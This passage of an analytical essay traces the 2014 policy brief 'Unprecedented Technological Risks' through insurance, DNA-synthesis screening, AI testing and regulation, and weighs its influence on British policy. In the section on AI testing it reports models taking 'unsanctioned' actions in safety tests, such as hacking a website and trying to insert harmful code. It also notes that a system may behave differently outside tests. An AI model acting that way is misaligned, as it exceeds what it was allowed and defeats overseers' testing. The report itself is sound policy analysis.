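Both places have adopted part of the proposal, but neither has the proposed single hotline for every dangerous field. Protecting people from dismissal does not give them an expert to call.

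### Compulsory insurance

"Unprecedented Technological Risks" also recommends that institutes in potentially dangerous fields buy insurance against catastrophic accidents. An insurer would charge more for riskier work, so an institute choosing between two equally promising experiments would prefer the safer one. The institute would also have a financial reason to improve its safety procedures.

The idea is elegant, but it conflicts with the brief's own premises. Insurers set premiums mainly from past claims, and there are none for an unprecedented catastrophe. The disagreement over influenza research that Beard and colleagues describe shows how bad this problem could be. An insurer also couldn't pay for a pandemic that killed a hundred million people. Nuclear power offers a partial solution. US reactor operators must carry insurance up to a limit, and a 1957 law caps their liability. But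 a premium for capped cover reflects only part of the possible harm, and the brief is concerned most with the largest disasters.

The Global Priorities Project continued this work with a "preliminary policy idea" on biosafety in 2014. In 2015, a life scientist interning there prepared overviews of gain-of-function research, which gives viruses new abilities such as spreading more easily. In 2016, Cotton-Barratt and two colleagues proposed that the funders or institutes behind such research pay its expected cost to society, through insurance or a direct charge.

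Governments have not adopted the proposal for research laboratories, and current ideas about AI mostly concern liability, or who pays after something goes wrong. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025. A separate EU directive on defective products treats software as a product, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to apply it. Newsroom America noted in November that a White House AI task force had made recommendations on liability for cyberattacks. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard report on biosecurity, has an appendix on liability for the biological risks of AI models.

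Liability is a weaker incentive than insurance when the damage could exceed everything a company owns. The company can't lose more than that, so damage beyond that amount gives it no extra financial reason to be careful.

### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories can order DNA from companies that build it to a chosen sequence. "Unprecedented Technological Risks" recommended that these companies check all orders for toxicity and infectivity, verify their customers and keep records in case of a suspected attack.

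The practice was already about a decade old. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, trace it to 2002, when scientists made a poliovirus by chemical synthesis. Private organisations developed screening software in the mid-2000s, and companies used it voluntarily. The brief's contribution was to ask governments to make screening compulsory, which they have done only in part:

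| Place | Measure | Legal force | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | National policy of November 2026 | Binding condition of federal funding, fully in force from October 2027 | Purchases with federal life-science funding |
| US | Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act | Bill | All providers selling to US customers |
| UK | Guidance of October 2024 | Voluntary | All providers and users in the UK |
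| EU | Biotech Act | Proposed regulation | Listed technologies and sequences |

The United States first tied screening to federal research money in April 2024, according to the *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* page from ASPR, part of the US health department. But the government relied mainly on suppliers' own statements that they complied. *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, CITI Program's guide for research institutions, describes independent verification as the main change in the new policy.

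Under the policy, federally funded researchers may buy only from suppliers that screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an article from the non-profit security group NTI. Suppliers must also use a screening system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, report suspicious orders, and keep records for eight years. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years.

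*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the journal *Science*, describes mixed reactions to the new rules. Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomed the change from voluntary to verified screening. But Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries that someone could avoid the 50-nucleotide threshold by dividing an order among several suppliers, and Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that people can alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch. NIST also has a lot to do in a short time, and Endy is unsure it will get the money.

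Benchtop synthesisers are another difficulty because they make DNA inside the laboratory, bypassing supplier checks. They are a small, real example of the distributed manufacturing that "Unprecedented Technological Risks" warned about, but its screening proposal covered only companies that take orders. Under the new policy, a benchtop machine must block any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Gronvall notes that this applies to new machines, while many older ones are already in use.

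Privately funded laboratories remain outside the policy, and a future administration could change it. According to AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, a bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would cover every provider that sells to American customers. NTI hopes for a law early in the next Congress. According to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of DNA synthesis companies signed an open letter supporting mandatory screening.

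The British guidance is more detailed than the brief but just as easy to ignore. *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* (2024), from the government's technology department (DSIT), describes how to compare each stretch of 50 nucleotides with known sequences. If the closest match is to a regulated pathogen or toxin, and the sequence does not also occur in an unregulated organism, the provider should check why the customer wants it. The guidance encourages providers to screen all of a customer's short orders together, but says providers need better ways to detect orders split between companies.

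UK law does require anyone who wants to keep or use certain dangerous pathogens or their harmful genetic material to notify the Home Office first, and an offence can bring up to five years in prison. But Parallel Parliament's *Genetics* (2026) records a parliamentary answer from February in which the minister Lord Vallance confirmed that the screening guidance itself was voluntary. By August, ministers were considering a law, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026). The new prime minister, Andy Burnham, had meanwhile disbanded the technology department.

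The EU is at an earlier stage. The Commission proposed its Biotech Act in December 2025. In the text, which the Council of the EU circulated, the Commission criticised "divergent or absent national rules". The EESC (2026), an EU advisory committee, welcomed the proposal's list of sensitive technologies and sequences that would be subject to controls. The Parliament and the Council must agree on the text before it becomes law, according to the European Parliament's *European Biotech Act* summary. Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive* reported that health ministers held only a first debate on it in June 2026.

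RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* compares voluntary guidance, conditions on research funding and EU-wide regulation, which are roughly the current British, current American and proposed European approaches, respectively. Rules in a large market might also spread abroad without a treaty. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that foreign companies could adopt screening to keep selling to the United States, which would help even where a government refused to cooperate.

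"Unprecedented Technological Risks" described engineered viruses and AGI as separate dangers, but this proposal has since become closely connected to AI. Governments now worry that AI could help people design pathogens long before anyone builds an AGI.

### Other biological proposals

Several of the brief's other proposals about disease have made progress. In Britain, 14 government departments and agencies track outbreaks with the Biothreats Radar, which combines official data with public information. They relied on it during a hantavirus outbreak in 2026. The government also held Exercise Pegasus, its largest pandemic exercise, with thousands of participants from emergency workers to ministers. A Cambridge team designed a vaccine entirely with AI, intended to protect against whole families of viruses, beginning with coronaviruses. The UK government supports an international effort to have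 vaccines ready within 100 days of a new threat.

These are substantial steps towards early warning, emergency planning and broad-spectrum vaccines. But "Unprecedented Technological Risks" called for planning to focus on the most extreme scenarios, in which the country's leaders might be infected. A very large exercise doesn't necessarily test plans for a very severe disease.

The United States has gone further on research oversight. *Unprecedented Technological Risks* recommended that a government body oversee public funding of work like the Dutch bird flu experiment, which produced an airborne form of the virus. According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), the head of the National Institutes of Health said some research, including dangerous gain-of-function work, is too risky to pursue. The new White House policy makes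 researchers, institutions and funders accountable for reporting high-risk work.

### Safe environments for testing AI

For AI, "Unprecedented Technological Risks" recommended that governments subsidise safe virtual environments so that developers would test new systems inside them by default. An accident during development could then cause little harm. The subsidy would make the safe choice cheaper without requiring developers to get permission.

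State testing institutes now do something similar. Britain founded what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023 to evaluate the most advanced models. In August 2026, according to The Star, the institute reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken "unsanctioned" actions during safety tests, including hacking a website and trying to insert harmful code into software. These actions closely resemble the kind of accident the brief describes.

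But the institutes mostly examine models that companies have already built, while "Unprecedented Technological Risks" recommended protection during development as well. The institutes' access also depends largely on companies' cooperation. In his order of June 2026, President Trump asked companies to give the US government voluntary access to their models but did not require them to obtain approval. Governments have adopted the testing half of the proposal in substance, without making a safe environment the default for development. Even a good test can miss problems, since a system may behave differently once it has access to real money, computers and people.

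### Duties on AI companies

"Unprecedented Technological Risks" did not anticipate that a few large companies would develop the most powerful AI systems, or that governments would regulate those companies directly. It proposed legal duties for research institutes and DNA suppliers, but for AI it proposed only a subsidy.

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, test their models and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. California's 2025 act sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and its strictest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it.

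Both laws rely on the fact that training a leading model takes so much computing power that regulators can find the few companies able to do it. "Unprecedented Technological Risks" largely overlooked this when it contrasted new technologies with nuclear weapons. The computing requirement gives governments some control over the first developers, even if others can build similar systems more cheaply later.

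## How far the brief influenced later AI policy

The 2014 brief probably helped bring an argument about catastrophic technological risk into the British government. There is much less reason to think it changed AI policy, since no government is known to have made a decision because of it. The brief also made points that became common in AI policy years later, but this is weak evidence of influence because other people were making similar points.

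### The invitation to write a government chapter

GPP reported in 2015 that the brief had circulated within the UK government and led to an invitation for Beckstead and Ord to write a chapter for the Chief Scientific Adviser's annual report. The invitation is the most specific effect on record, but the claim comes from GPP, which coordinated the brief.

In *Good policy ideas that won’t happen (yet)*, Bowerman (2014) wrote that senior civil servants, advisers and politicians had read the brief. He mentioned the invitation as another success, but did not say that the brief had led to it. GPP also had a reason to present its work favourably. In the online question-and-answer session *We are Seb Farquhar and Owen Cotton-Barratt from the Global Priorities Project*, Farquhar and Cotton-Barratt said that GPP was trying to raise £100,000 by the end of May 2015.

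If the brief did lead to the invitation, it probably did so as a draft. The Future of Humanity Institute published the final version on 1 September 2014, and Bowerman wrote about the invitation on 14 September. Two weeks is very little time for officials to read a report and recruit its authors, but people involved in policy had been reading drafts since at least March.

Government publications confirm only part of this account. Beckstead and Ord's chapter appeared in *Innovation* (2014), the Government Office for Science's volume of evidence, and its first reference is to the brief, which they list as a working paper. In a foreword, the Chief Scientific Adviser, Mark Walport, thanks all the contributors and says that they helped him develop his conclusions, but he doesn't explain why he chose Beckstead and Ord.

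He could also have found them through Ian Goldin, the director of the Oxford Martin School, where Ord worked. Goldin wrote another chapter for the same volume, and the Oxford Martin School (2014) announced both chapters together when the report came out on 19 November. Goldin encouraged the school's researchers to work on policy, so he may have recommended Ord regardless of the brief.

### What Beckstead and Ord changed

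The chapter is recognisably a revision of the brief. Both texts warn that AI could give one country a "decisive strategic advantage" and that new technologies could catch "the political world" off guard. Beckstead and Ord kept all four reasons for governments' neglect and four of the five worrying features, leaving out the one about historical frequencies. The rest changed considerably:

| | The brief | The chapter |
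|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Global catastrophes, some of them existential | Existential risks |
| Technologies | Synthetic biology, geoengineering, distributed manufacturing, AGI | Engineered pathogens and AI, with geoengineering in a separate case study |
| Likelihood | Above 10% in a century for a technological catastrophe | "Low-probability", with no overall figure |
| Economic cost | At least $200 billion a year | No estimate |
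| Discussion of AI | How AGI could gain power or cause an accident | What AI researchers believe |
| Recommendations | Sixteen proposals | Mainly horizon scanning, risk assessment and research |

Most of these changes made the argument more cautious. The brief said that experts "widely recognised" the scenarios as significant risks, while the chapter says that experts recognise them as "potential low-probability high-impact events". A government reader would find the chapter's wording easier to accept, and it doesn't rely on the conference survey behind the 10% figure.

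Beckstead and Ord also added an argument that technology is more dangerous than nature. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If natural disasters had a 1 in 500 chance of causing human extinction in each century, the chance of surviving this long would be:

(1 − 1/500)²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1.8%

The true risk is therefore probably lower. They repeated the calculation for *Homo erectus*, which survived for about 18,000 centuries, using a risk of 1 in 5,000 per century. They say the chance of surviving that long is also below 2%, but it is about 2.7%. The mistake makes little difference to the conclusion that natural extinction is unlikely in any one century.

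Technological risks have no comparable record, because people have had nuclear weapons for less than a century. Beckstead and Ord instead cite Kennedy's estimate of the odds of nuclear war, and doubt that humanity could get through 500 centuries without a technological catastrophe. They call this evidence "tentative", which is fair, because it depends heavily on Kennedy's impression of a single crisis.

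Beckstead and Ord cut the most from the section on AI. They left out almost all of the brief's explanation of how AGI could become dangerous and instead discussed AI researchers' disagreement about the danger.

### The 2009 panel of AI researchers

The main evidence against them was the sceptical 2009 panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which the brief had not mentioned. The panel associated fears about AI's long-term future with the general public, science-fiction writers and futurists. It wanted scientists to tell people that radical outcomes were unlikely and to direct attention to more immediate problems.

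Beckstead and Ord replied that the panel might have misjudged opinion in its own field. The later survey by Müller and Bostrom suggested more concern, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the most widely used AI textbook, had begun to speak publicly about AI as a possible existential risk. Beckstead and Ord also questioned whether anyone was an expert on the long-term future of AI. That doubt is a good reason not to defer to the panel, but it applies equally to the researchers who answered the survey.

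The two sides were closer on what to do. The panel wanted more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex computer systems, to reduce unexpected outcomes. Beckstead and Ord wanted the risk investigated more deeply and included in the government's horizon scanning. A government could accept either recommendation without believing that a catastrophe was likely.

### The Chief Scientific Adviser's response

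Walport and Craig (2014) gave the chapter's subject one paragraph in *Innovation*, the main report that accompanied the volume of evidence. They accepted that governments must "constantly scan the horizon" for such dangers. But they called these dangers a "very narrow class of risk" and cautioned readers about the "Pandora's box" argument, in which a new technology sets off unforeseen consequences that threaten humanity. They wrote that people had opened Pandora's box when they discovered fire. None of their recommendations concerned AI or existential risk.

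Walport and Craig's general approach also conflicted with the brief. They thought it made little sense to discuss the risks of a technology such as nanotechnology as a whole, and wanted governments to examine particular uses instead. This works well for judging whether a nanoparticle is safe in a household product, but less well for AGI, because a system that could do almost anything would have no short list of uses to examine.

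"Unprecedented Technological Risks" warned that industry lobbying would leave dangerous technologies with too few rules. Walport and Craig raised a different concern: regulators get into trouble for permitting something harmful but usually not for blocking something useful, so regulation can become too cautious. Both problems are real, but excessive caution is more likely where a strong regulator already exists, as with medicines, and advanced AI had no such regulator in 2014.

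Walport and Craig used geoengineering as a clear example of a technology that requires international decisions, because one country's actions could endanger others. "Unprecedented Technological Risks" had made the same point, as had Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh in their case study. So the argument reached Walport, the government's most senior scientist, who accepted a small part of it and was wary of the rest.

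### GPP's other work with officials

GPP may have had more practical success with the UK's national risk assessment. It thought the government's method for scoring the impact of disasters was poorly founded. It sent officials a short paper on this, met them, and then sent a second paper. GPP understood that the officials had made some of the changes it wanted, although other people had also requested some of these.

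This came closer to changing a decision than anything the brief is known to have done, but it was about scoring disasters in general. It also suggests what kind of advice officials could use. Farquhar and Cotton-Barratt said that decision-makers were too busy to do much research, so it was best to learn what they were struggling with and get a short printed document into their offices.

Larger ideas made little progress. According to Bowerman, the Centre for Effective Altruism met UK policymakers more than a dozen times in a year and found that most of its proposals could not attract political support. The researchers looked closely at two proposals for improving policymakers' knowledge of technological risk: an international scientific panel on biotechnology, like the one on climate change, and a parliamentary inquiry into unprecedented technological risk. Both were premature because experts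 did not yet agree on the nature of the problem.

Officials were more willing to accept that there was a problem than the researchers had expected, but they then looked to the researchers for the solution. A brief that mostly explains why a danger matters can persuade such readers without giving them much to do, and the sixteen proposals in "Unprecedented Technological Risks" were only a sentence or two each.

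Farquhar and Cotton-Barratt thought 5 to 15 years was a more appropriate timescale for influencing policy than 1 to 3, so a lack of early results doesn't show that the brief failed. The long delay also makes any later effect harder to trace, because by 2020 officials had heard about these risks from many other sources. Farquhar and Cotton-Barratt also had no figures for how many people had downloaded the brief.

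### Later work by the same people

The brief's authors and institutions returned to its argument several times. This shows that they still believed it, but not that the brief persuaded anyone else.

The Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017), funded by Finland's foreign ministry, took its definition of existential risk word for word from Beckstead and Ord's chapter. Only one of its six authors, Cotton-Barratt, had helped write the brief. The report kept the brief's argument that individual countries will underinvest in a global public good, but added nuclear war, extreme climate change and global totalitarianism to the list of dangers. It dropped the brief's separate section on distributed manufacturing.

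They were also more specific about geoengineering. They thought a sudden stop was the only one of its known direct effects that could plausibly cause an existential catastrophe. They warned that a lack of international rules might be holding back safe research, whereas the brief's main concern had been that a country would go ahead alone.

Three years after the brief, the report recommended that governments develop rules for geoengineering research, hold international exercises for severe engineered pandemics, and give existential risk more international attention. More than 50 researchers and policymakers helped to narrow over 100 proposals down to these three. The pandemic exercises developed the brief's call to plan for the most extreme emergencies. The report discussed AI in its own section, but none of the three recommendations was specifically about it.

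Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) took the subject to a much wider audience. The brief treated the loss of future generations as a short supplement to its economic calculation, while Ord made the value of the long-term future central and discussed discounting in an appendix. According to Sandberg, the UK prime minister quoted the book in a speech to the UN General Assembly. This is better evidence of political attention than any available for the brief, but it doesn't show that the book changed policy.

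*Future Proof* (2021), a report led by Ord and Mercer, discussed how Britain could become more resilient to extreme risks. According to Sandberg, a minister, the Paymaster General, mentioned it favourably in a speech. By then Ord had advised the Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science, so he no longer needed a policy brief to reach officials.

Ord had also become more precise about which officials should do what. In *Written evidence (RSK0033)*, he proposed separate units in several government departments, including one for extreme climate change and another for the electricity grid. A defence unit would make sure that nobody built AI into the systems for commanding nuclear weapons. The brief had recommended addressing unprecedented risks as a single class. Dividing the work among departments loses some of that unity but makes clearer who is responsible when something goes wrong.

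MacAskill returned to the subject with Fin Moorhouse in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They argue that AI able to speed up research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years, bringing new weapons of mass destruction and new opportunities to seize power. "Unprecedented Technological Risks" had presented AGI as one of four separate threats, whereas MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that it could cause many threats to arrive almost together. They still recommend preparing in advance.

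### The case against a large influence

Sandberg gives the brief little credit in his history of FHI, the institute that published it. He names it only in a footnote that lists examples of policy reports. He traces FHI's prominence in AI to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which he says helped start a global conversation, and FHI's work on AI governance mainly to a programme Allan Dafoe set up in 2017. The programme became FHI's largest team and left the university in 2021 as the Centre for the Governance of AI.

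Sandberg admits that his account is incomplete and biased. But the bias should favour the brief, because he was describing the achievements of an institute where he had worked for many years. He reported the speeches that mentioned *The Precipice* and *Future Proof*, so he would probably have included an important decision that resulted from the brief if he had known of one.

Interviews with policymakers suggest another reason for doubt. For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people between late 2019 and 2020. All of them worked on AI or biotechnology, and they included officials from the UK government, the US Congress, the UN and the European Commission, as well as people from companies and civil society. The interviewees were widely sceptical of governments' ability to manage catastrophic risks, rather than of the risks themselves. One adviser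 predicted in late 2019 that the world would take pandemic preparedness seriously only after something had happened.

This supports the brief's account of why governments neglect such dangers. It also suggests that policymakers did not lack warnings. One interviewee compared lawmakers to single parents with three jobs, who have time to think only about the next problem. Another said that talk of global catastrophic risk "scares" senior leaders, and that "tail end risk mitigation" might better fit how they already think. The brief's cover, which mentions the "accidental deaths of billions of people", may have put off some of the officials it was meant to persuade.

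Nathan and Hyams found their interviewees through trusted contacts and further introductions, so the group probably took catastrophic risk more seriously than most policymakers do. Some of their evidence also allows for influence that nobody could document. One interviewee read theoretical work on the dangers of AGI and then brought those dangers to decision-makers' attention. Another thought that a small conversation with a future decision-maker might be the most influential thing they had ever done, but said they would "never know".

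### Similar conclusions from other people

In October 2023, the Government Office for Science published a paper on the future of AI, which concluded that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from highly capable AI, although many experts thought the likelihood very low (The Journal, 2023). In a chapter the same office published nine years earlier, Beckstead and Ord had also concluded that nobody could rule the risk out.

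The resemblance is striking, but officials had many other reasons to reach this conclusion by 2023. AI had become far more capable, and leading researchers were warning about it. *Managing AI Risks* (2023), a short paper by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Russell and others, covers malicious uses of AI and an irreversible loss of human control. None of the brief's seven authors co-wrote it.

At least two of these researchers had links to FHI. Russell had given the keynote address at a conference FHI hosted in Oxford in 2013, and Jan Brauner, his co-author on the 2023 paper, had contributed to FHI's research on Covid-19. FHI may well have influenced the wider discussion through its conferences, books and former staff, but that influence would not have depended on the brief.

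"Unprecedented Technological Risks" was not the first work to make the argument either. Bostrom wrote about the limits of trial and error in 2002. Richard Posner, whose smallpox scenario the brief quotes, published a book in 2004 that, as Nathan and Hyams note, systematically explained why governments do too little about catastrophic risks. The brief contributed a twelve-page version of these ideas that a civil servant might read.
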